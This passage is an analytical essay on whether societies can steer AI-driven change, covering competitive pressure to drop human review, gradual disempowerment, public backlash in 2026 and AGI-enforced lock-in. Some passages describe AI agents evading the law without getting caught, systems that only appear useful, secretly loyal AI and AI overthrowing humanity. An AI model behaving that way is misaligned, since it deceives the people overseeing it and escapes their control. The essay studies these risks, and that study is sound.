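| 3 | 34% | £6.1m | £12.6m |
| 5 | 25% | £4.2m | £14.3m |
| 10 | 10% | £1.0m | £17.2m |

If both banks dropped review on the same day, each would keep half the market and earn £9 million a year. Both owners would prefer that both banks kept it, since each would then earn £10 million. Yet each bank does better by dropping review, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the first year, a bank whose rival keeps review earns £10.6 million by dropping it and £10 million by keeping it. A bank whose rival has dropped review earns £9 million by dropping it too and £8.3 million by keeping it.

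How quickly borrowers switch banks affects the timing of the drift but not its direction. If the ratio fell by only 5% a year, Ash would take 43 years, rather than ten, to shrink to a tenth of the market. A forecaster who misjudged borrowers' habits could therefore predict the correct outcome but get the date wrong by decades.

The direction depends on review costing the bank more than it saves. If reviewers prevented losses worth more than 5% of Ash's costs, Ash would be the cheaper bank and would gain customers. The city could also change the direction by making review compulsory or fining banks that skip it. If inspectors caught one unreviewed loan in ten, the fine would have to exceed half the cost of making a loan, because the bank saves 5% on every loan and pays the fine on only a tenth of them.

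Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, prove a related result about firms that foresee all the consequences of replacing workers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving. The worker it lays off then spends less at every firm in the industry, so with ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs. In their illustrative case, automating a task saves 70% of a wage and removes 35% of a wage from the industry's sales. If each further task is also harder to automate, until the last one costs a full wage to convert, ten firms would automate 66.5% of tasks, although all of them would earn more if they stopped at 35%. With very many firms, the figure is 70%, and the owners' entire gain from automation disappears.

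A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss. The problem also shrinks if laid-off workers find new incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements cannot hold, since every firm profits by breaking them, but the firms in their model choose only once, while real rivals compete year after year and can punish one another for cheating. A tax on automation works in the model if it equals the sales that each firm causes the others to lose. Someone with authority over all the firms could therefore steer the industry, even though no single firm can.

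### A future that almost nobody would choose

No such authority exists above the world's nations. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that a society sets up on purpose, such as a market or an election, does not count.

Assadi uses the rise of agriculture as a historical example. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. A hunter-gatherer who understood how food supply affects population might have predicted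 the spread of farming without foreseeing any particular battle, but a band that refused to farm would only have lost its land sooner.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Strong coordination could do the same without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group ignore its competitors without being conquered. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers in this way on remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean.

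If an evolutionary future is certain without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone might think there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives 21%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption of certainty, because patchy cooperation and moderate defences might be enough to keep some choices open.

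Modern countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi suspects that their freedom to do so is temporary. People today are rich enough to afford such choices, and technology changes before competition can eliminate the institutions poorly suited to it. If growth and invention eventually slow, competition may again determine which institutions survive. That could take centuries, which would make Assadi's argument a poor guide to the next few decades.

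Selection among AI systems could work much faster, because new generations can follow one another quickly. Hendrycks argues that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to earn more. Hendrycks also expects companies to remove human checks "in the name of efficiency" after AI systems have gone months without an error.

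Selection doesn't always favour the ruthless, however. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals had offspring. Mohseni finds that well-behaved AI systems can survive competition as long as someone reliably penalises badly behaved ones, whether monitors who catch them, developers who retire them or customers who leave. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on whether the people selecting AI systems can tell useful ones from those that only appear useful.

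### Is the drift really unstoppable?

Whether AI can replace people in nearly every role is an open empirical question. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. But he allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be more profitable to use that energy for AI and let people starve. So far AI has replaced only some workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But people could lose their bargaining power long before AI replaced all of them. In the example from Mohseni's model, they lose it once AI can reach 80% of its output alone, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and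 AI may outcompete unaided people first.

Even if wages vanished, the owners of companies and land would still receive an income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these owners could have AI invest their money, and that their spending would still decide which culture sells. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The essay therefore expects power to end up with a few people if AI systems pursue what their operators want. In that case, its guess is that a future in which everyone loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This would be little comfort to most people, but it would contradict the claim that nobody can steer society, because the few who kept control could steer it in their own interest.

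Defenders of the theory can reply that owners who insist on staying in charge will lose to owners who don't. That depends on whether staying in charge puts them at a lasting disadvantage. If Ash's disadvantage lasted only one year, while its engineers found a cheap way to check the lending agent, Ash would keep 44% of the market indefinitely. A permanent disadvantage, however small, would push its share towards zero. An agent that made money as aggressively as any other, but let its owner decide how to spend it, might leave the owner almost as competitive as its rivals. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can build such an agent and whether its owner could verify that it was one.

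Competition is also weaker in some places than the theory assumes, and states can sometimes restrain it. The city has only one permit office, so it could keep human review without losing customers to a faster rival, though the city might lose some builders to its neighbours. Banks do compete, but a national government can impose the same rule on all of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few parties would have to agree, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where the race was taking them. The case for an unstoppable drift is much stronger for armies than for building permits, because no government can order a rival power to keep its soldiers in the loop, and a secret breach of an agreement to do so could be decisive.

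History gives only limited support to the idea that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Modern states pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil. Laws, elections and sympathy evidently provide some of the protection. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since by Mohseni's account they claim only that institutions served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. They can also point out that pensioners have working children and live in states that still need workers. No society has yet stopped needing nearly all of its people, so nobody knows how long these protections would last in one that did.

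### Short-sighted policy

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if the drift is slow, people should have time to notice it and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual decline include reinforcing feedback but leave out correcting feedback. Some work from 2026 suggests that the correction might not come because governments and firms attend to what is urgent and visible, and neglect slow structural change.

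Sahoo treats this short-sightedness as a separate cause of disempowerment. AI systems that compete for attention promote vivid crises, so officials move money and staff from prevention to emergencies. Experts in long-term problems leave or lose their skills, and the officials who remain hand more decisions to AI. The AI systems keep applying values that people gave them years earlier, and fewer and fewer officials can challenge them.

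In Sahoo's model, a government's capacity to make its own decisions is multiplied each year by

1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09

where *D* is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, and the 0.09 applies only in years when officials leave their skills unused. A government that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity a year, or half in less than four years. In the simulations, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, or after anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Formal rights to challenge AI decisions, together with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, postpone that point to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo thinks that avoiding it would take more drastic changes, including protected budgets for prevention and some decisions that officials must make without relying on AI.

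These dates deserve little weight. The formula has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, and the rate of loss affects only the date. The historical evidence is also unreliable. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The amounts and percentages cannot both be right, because the federal government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. The mechanism is more believable than the model, because unused skills do fade and a minister gets more credit for handling a flood than for preventing one.

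*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that the resulting fragility is foreseeable, but that employers ignore it because their incentives reward immediate gains. Many firms also act as if AI will keep getting steadily better at replacing workers, which is far from certain. But planning further ahead would not by itself solve the problem for firms, since those in *The AI Layoff Trap* foresee everything and still automate too much. Short-sightedness does more damage in a government, because a government could impose the tax that would stop firms from doing this.

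## The view that societies react and can correct their course

A more hopeful view is that governments will restrain competing firms because citizens who lose jobs, money or control will demand it. In the imaginary city, shopkeepers in the declining district would complain, a newspaper would investigate, and a candidate for mayor would promise to restrict the lending agent. They would need to see what was going wrong and have the means to change it, but they wouldn't need a long-range forecast.

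### Theories of decline without resistance

Jedlička criticises theories of gradual decline for treating people as passive onlookers, and his complaint that they leave out correcting feedback is part of this criticism. He concentrates on gradual disempowerment and on a theory by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. Jedlička finds this passivity implausible because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

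The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues recognise that people can correct their institutions today and give reasons why this might stop working. But they say little about how people would fight back while they still could, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolution.

### How people might push back

People respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. Like the forecast of a housing slump, a forecast that AI will eliminate junior office jobs could influence what happens. Firms might stop training beginners, which would help make the forecast come true, or voters might demand protection for those jobs, which would help prevent the losses. Jedlička adds that when a company lays people off, the real cause matters less politically than whom the public blames.

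Beliefs change the course of events when people organise around them. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička sees early signs of the same process in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and Hollywood writers' 2023 demands for rules on AI. Many of the workers whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would have reason to defend those companies, and Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" facing a movement of "anti-AI radicals".

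Institutions can make early choices last. Britain settled its railway "gauge war" with an Act of Parliament in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the shift from more than twenty gauges to one. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models and what they train those models to refuse, may likewise carry over into later systems.

Countries will also differ in how they respond to AI. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses, and that China's Communist Party can restrict both AI and public criticism of it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If AI spreads at different speeds under different rules, people are less likely to lose influence everywhere at once.

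People also have psychological reasons to resist. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back, so a controlling or intrusive AI system may provoke defiance. But people become attached to machines too. Jedlička describes a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that did not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Children who grow up with AI companions may later oppose restrictions on them.

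Not all of these mechanisms help a society correct its course. Early choices can preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and attachment and financial interest can both strengthen support for AI. Jedlička makes a good case that people will react, but not that their reactions will together correct the society's course.

### Branching futures and the "social singularity"

Because these mechanisms affect one another, Jedlička expects the future to branch. Similar AI systems might lead to disempowerment in one country, strict limits in another and violent conflict in a third. Societies might also reverse direction or change suddenly after years of apparent calm.

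He coins the term "social singularity" for one such change. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far or so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity happens when people's expectation of that point changes society enough to redirect how they develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protest or a delay in passing regulations would not qualify. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one, in which case the prediction would have made itself false. Or people might ignore the warnings, and the technological singularity would follow anyway.

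Jedlička admits he has no systematic method for predicting which branch a society will take or when a given mechanism will become decisive. He also allows that events could follow the theories of gradual decline for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. This makes his account hard to refute, since it is compatible with decades of decline.

It also supports only half of the hopeful view. If futures branch, a society's direction is harder to foresee than believers in an unstoppable drift suppose. But a revolt can change a society's path without taking it where the rebels wanted to go, so branching alone doesn't show that people can steer.

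### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller account of how people could stay in control. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They do not try to describe the distant future. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

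Their first claim is that AI will change society slowly, even if the technology improves quickly. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. AI faces similar delays where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn by trial and error would have caused crashes.

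Narayanan and Kapoor also regard human control as something that people can design. They doubt that either training AI to have the right goals or having a person approve every decision will be enough. They partly agree with the pessimists about human approval, since they expect the reviewer to start approving decisions without checking them or the careful firm to lose out to a less safe one, as Ash lost out to Birch. They favor methods that cost less than constant review. Auditors can test a system before and during use. A circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a set limit, and engineers can give it only the access it needs and make its actions reversible. In the imaginary city, the lending agent might have to stop and call a human if credit to any district fell by more than 5% in a month.

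Some firms would still cut corners, so *AI as Normal Technology* also relies on regulation. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators once neglected safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the cost of doing so. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise was less cautious than its rival Waymo and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence. These were all races between companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their argument.

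Narayanan and Kapoor favor building resilience over relying on long-range forecasts. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They recommend measures that would limit the damage in many possible futures, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for a free press. Some of their other proposals are riskier. For example, making powerful AI widely available would prevent a few companies from controlling it, but could make a dangerous system harder to contain.

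### How these expectations fared in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in July, saying it holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. He still defended it in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

The labour market has mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average. In a July talk, Narayanan said that coding had been only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that in every case he and his colleagues examined, companies that blamed AI for layoffs had been under financial pressure. The evidence for particular occupations is less consistent. The original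 essay listed translators among the few who had lost many jobs to AI, but the July talk describes their employment as more or less stable.

Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm could safely automate with the first agent but not the second. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

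Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other expectations look weaker. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. By July 2026 Narayanan called the adoption of coding agents particularly rapid, and more than half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were adopting agents, though often only as pilots. He also thought that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This is a reason to doubt their judgement of what AI will be unable to do, but it does not refute their claim about slow social change, which is meant to hold however fast the technology improves.

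In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that slow adoption gives little protection against criminals, who can attack a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to reorganise. They acknowledged that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, on which people with different views of AI's dangers agree. On the podcast *Capitalisn't*, Narayanan agreed that competition with China might override the usual brakes on new technology.

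In the July talk, Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems did what people intended. He wants policy and politics to prevent it. His argument is mainly that people can avoid handing decisions over to AI, so it offers less reassurance about a society that has already done so.

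### The politics of 2026

AI drew plenty of public reaction in 2026. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns dominated public debate in September. This followed a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. By Sinha's count, such alarm has returned at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. That pattern could mean concern is building, or that it fades each time before much changes.

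The concern appeared in advertising for the November midterm elections. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Spending on them was up to $60 million by some estimates, according to the group, which found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. The group wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, so it has an interest in presenting the issue as a vote-winner.

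Voters also decided some questions directly. They sided with opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. A Stanford law professor saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

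The industry mobilised too. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z spent heavily to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the backlash made such groups change tactics. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In this round of the mobilisation and counter-mobilisation that Jedlička describes, the industry's spending did not get it the result it wanted.

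Accounts differ on how much AI influenced the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. But a Republican pollster quoted by Mills found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both could be right, since an issue can decide a close local race, or add to anger about electricity bills, without being many voters' main concern. When the same pollster asked people which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

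None of this has changed society's course yet. A town that blocks a data centre changes where the computers are, but the bank in that town can still let an AI system decide its loans. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which will let them investigate the administration, block nominees and bargain over spending (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But they do not take control until January 2027, and President Donald Trump can veto their bills.

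The closest thing to a national change is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This would provide some of the auditing that Kapoor and Narayanan found missing in May. But the commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. The accord would count as a correction if an auditor's finding led a company to withhold or change a profitable system, but it is too early to know whether that will happen.

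### Time, leverage and a shared diagnosis

Whether a correction arrives in time depends on how fast the problem grows compared with how fast people respond. Suppose that the public notices loans made without human review once they make up 5% of a city's lending, and that passing and enforcing a law takes four years. If their share doubles every four years, it will be 10% when the law takes effect. If it doubles every year, it will be 80%, and by then the banks may have dismissed the people who could do the reviews. The argument that societies can correct their course therefore depends heavily on AI being adopted slowly. A society that can't slow the problem has to respond faster, for example by giving a regulator the power to act before a new law passes.

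People also need leverage to correct their course. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, had very little. Most of them could not vote, and Parliament made breaking textile frames punishable by death. Farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, so they show that people resist, but are weaker evidence that resistance works. Voters in 2026 have much more leverage than the Luddites did. The theory of gradual disempowerment allows for this, but predicts that they will lose it. A backlash in 2026 therefore cannot show whether people could still correct their course in 2050. But it could matter a great deal if people used it to protect their leverage.

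To correct its course, a society also needs rough agreement about what has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. AI decisions about credit, hiring and rents look more like the social media case, because the harm is spread over many systems and each decision may seem reasonable on its own.

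The midterms suggest that Americans agree more about being uneasy than about why. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills heard from angry voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but who did not point to any single thing AI had done. He admitted that policymakers do not yet have robust answers for workers who fear losing their jobs. The public may also correct the wrong thing if companies are blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, as Narayanan believes. Voters may then demand limits on automation that save few jobs, while no one examines the lending agent.

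### When the correction makes things worse

Even a well-aimed correction can destabilise a society if it comes late. Suppose that AI rules are 10 points laxer than voters want on some scale of strictness, and that each election moves the rules by *k* times the gap that voters perceive. If voters know the present gap *g*, the next gap is (1 − *k*) × *g*. With *k* at 1.2, the rules become 2 points too strict and then 0.4 points too lax, and the problem soon disappears. But if voters react to the gap as it stood one election earlier, the rule becomes

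next gap = present gap − *k* × previous gap

If the gap is 10 at two elections in a row, the same *k* now gives gaps of −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 at the next five, where a minus sign means the rules are too strict. The swings grow because *k* is too large for the delay. With up-to-date information they would die out for any *k* between 0 and 2, but with a delay of one election they die out only if *k* is below 1. Voters who learn late what AI is doing would therefore do better to correct it gently, although people who have waited years for a response are likely to want a drastic one.

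Real politics has no such fixed rule, and people can react in ways other than voting. Jedlička expects that some conflicts over AI could turn violent, with revolts against AI companies and researchers or against the people trying to restrain them. He thinks the timing and outcome of these revolts would be very hard to predict, as with past revolutions. A government that suppressed such a revolt could delay change for decades. It might also hand more of its policing to AI, which would give its citizens less leverage the next time they tried to change course.

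## The view that AI will let people foresee and choose the long-run future

Voters who react late can overshoot, and rebels can win without getting what they wanted. The last of the four views is that AI could help with both problems by showing people where their choices lead and helping them agree on what to do. In the imaginary city, planners would foresee the district's decline when the lending agent first tightened credit, and the banks, employers and permit office would agree on a way to prevent it. Some writers think people or AI systems might become good enough at steering to set a society's course for centuries, and some of these writers also fear it.

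### Forces that nobody chose

The essay *The Choice Transition* starts from the premise that no one planned most of the past. Physics produced planets, evolution produced humans, and human culture spread useful habits that nobody understood. People made cheese long before they knew about bacteria. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight.

People can now plan ahead, but mostly on a small or medium scale. They have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon. But people in the 1870s probably did not hope to leave their great-great-grandchildren a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. The US Constitution, the abolition of slavery, communism and the United Nations were all deliberate attempts to change the course of history. Some had great success, but all had important consequences that nobody expected. Other large changes came from many small choices.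 Factory farming, which many people find repugnant, arose because individuals wanted to eat meat and companies competed to supply it.

The "choice transition" is the process by which deliberate steering becomes the dominant force in history. Those steering might be a dictator, a group of AI systems or a well-informed electorate. They would not need to control everything, but they would understand a new force, such as an ideology or a technology, before it had much influence, and could decide whether to allow it. According to the essay, the change would likely be permanent, since they could stop any force that threatened their position.

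### Three barriers

The first barrier is that people do not understand how their actions affect the distant future. AI could help by processing more information and modelling the consequences of a plan, but how well it forecasts social outcomes has to be tested.

People also struggle to coordinate. They miss agreements that would benefit everyone because negotiation takes time, they want to keep secrets, or they don't trust each other to keep promises. AI agents could negotiate many deals at once and bring each agreement to their owners for approval. Two firms could give confidential information to agents created for one negotiation and then deleted. An AI inspector could check that a firm was keeping its promises without revealing anything else about it.

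Such an inspector could have helped Ash and Birch, the two banks that both lose if both drop human review. Each would keep its reviewers as long as the inspector confirmed that the other did too. But better coordination helps those who use it, and may not help the public. The same inspector could help the banks fix the price of loans, because a cartel also depends on its members' ability to catch cheats.

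The remaining barrier, and the one AI helps with least, is that most people care more about the near future than the distant one. A minister, for example, could use better forecasts just to win the next election. *The Choice Transition* suggests that people who do care about the distant future will put more effort into shaping what later generations want, so their influence may grow. It also says that fiercer competition between AI-run businesses could leave less room for steering. One reader of the essay objects that lasting control would mean controlling every kind of competition forever, even the competition between ideas among those who steer. The essay still considers it most likely that someone will eventually complete a choice transition.

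### Institutions that could outlast everyone

Rulers have long tried to make their institutions last. They fail partly because they die, because their successors want different things, and because soldiers and officials stop obeying. In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could remove these obstacles.

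In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a country that dominates the world could use AGI to make its constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, build police and military robots that obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. Later versions of the AGI would learn and change, so the government would periodically reload the original to check that they still pursued the same goal. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

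Copying the AGI makes its loss extremely unlikely. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. A single copy has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. If the government keeps five copies and at the end of each year replaces any that were destroyed, the AGI disappears only if all five are destroyed in the same year. The chance of that is one in ten billion a year, or about one in 10,000 over a million years.

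This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in all of them. Error correction preserves whatever the engineers first wrote, including their mistakes. The engineers would also have to give the AGI exactly the goal they intended, and current methods for doing so are imperfect.

Such a regime could reverse each departure from the constitution as it occurred, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature, without needing a forecast. It could therefore lock in a set of rules without knowing what life under them would eventually be like.

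MacAskill thinks that rulers could start securing their rule before they had the technology for permanent control. A world government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each step has a 95% chance of success. If every step secures only ten more years, the government has a 60% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. If each step secures twice as long as the one before, ten steps last more than 10,000 years, and the chance of completing them is still 60%. The argument depends on whether rulers can keep doubling the time they have secured. No past regime has done so for long, but past regimes could not design their successors.

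Several sources of change might also disappear. Once people had discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the existing order. A single dominant power would face no conquerors. If defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems, whoever settled a place first could keep it indefinitely.

### Predictable effects on the distant future

Many people who care about the very long run think that only preventing extinction makes a lasting difference, because other effects "wash out" over time. MacAskill argues against this view in the essay series *Better Futures*. An effect counts against the view only if it depends on which way events go, lasts for much of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good people should expect the future to be.

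MacAskill's first reply is that preventing extinction differs less than it seems to from other ways of influencing the long-run future. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here. Similarly, AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future already believes that some civilisations will predictably be better than others. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think such predictions are possible when comparing humans and AI but not when comparing, say, American and Chinese dominance.

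He also argues that past upheaval is weak evidence of future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, by about 18%. He doesn't derive these estimates from a model.

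The roulette comparison also shows the weak point in MacAskill's case, since knowing that the ball will stop does not tell a gambler where to bet. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that events this century could have lasting effects that depend on the path taken, but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good or bad. This objection is too harsh in the case of dictatorship. MacAskill argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to a moral argument, which gives us a reason to expect dictatorship to make the future worse. It is much harder to say whether immortality would make the future worse.

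The practical proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) reflect this uncertainty, and many aim to delay decisions. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, much as Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill also wants governments to guard against coups by people who control powerful AI, for example by buying military AI from several suppliers. He warns that he has not examined the proposals in depth and that many may be misguided or harmful, which suggests that identifying a present action with predictable effects on the distant future is harder than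 arguing that one exists.

### Who would be steering?

Better steering would be good only if the right people did it and could change their minds. *The Choice Transition* gives several reasons to expect that few people would do the steering. Workers could lose bargaining power, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. A company or country that leads in AI might gain a decisive advantage over the rest. AI systems could also manage the details for dictators, who have always had to rely on deputies they could not fully trust. *How to Make the Future Better* adds that engineers might build AI systems with secret loyalties to one leader.

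The people steering the future might also have mistaken moral beliefs. People in every past century held moral beliefs that later generations rejected, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without their elders' convictions. This source of progress would stop if parents could choose their children's values, or if most new minds were AI systems with values chosen by their makers. People might also edit their own minds. For example, a religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and would then not want to undo the change.

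For the same reasons, a bad ruler might never be removed. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who lives forever as a computer program and fills the army and police with copies of himself. A dictator might not need to frighten anyone, since he could design citizens who loved him. In *The Abolition of Man*, which *The Choice Transition* quotes, the writer C. S. Lewis argued that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, it would take power from all later generations.

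Even well-meaning people may feel obliged to lock in their values. A democrat who could rule out fascism forever might think it reckless not to, and a fascist could reason the same way about democracy.

People might also have to decide in a hurry. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier choice. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but people would still need time to think, argue and hold elections.

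### What a central planner cannot know

The main objection to this view is older than AI. In the 1930s, some economists argued that a well-informed planning board could direct a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered that no board could be well enough informed, because the facts it needs never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics can't convey such knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important to a particular decision. Planners therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

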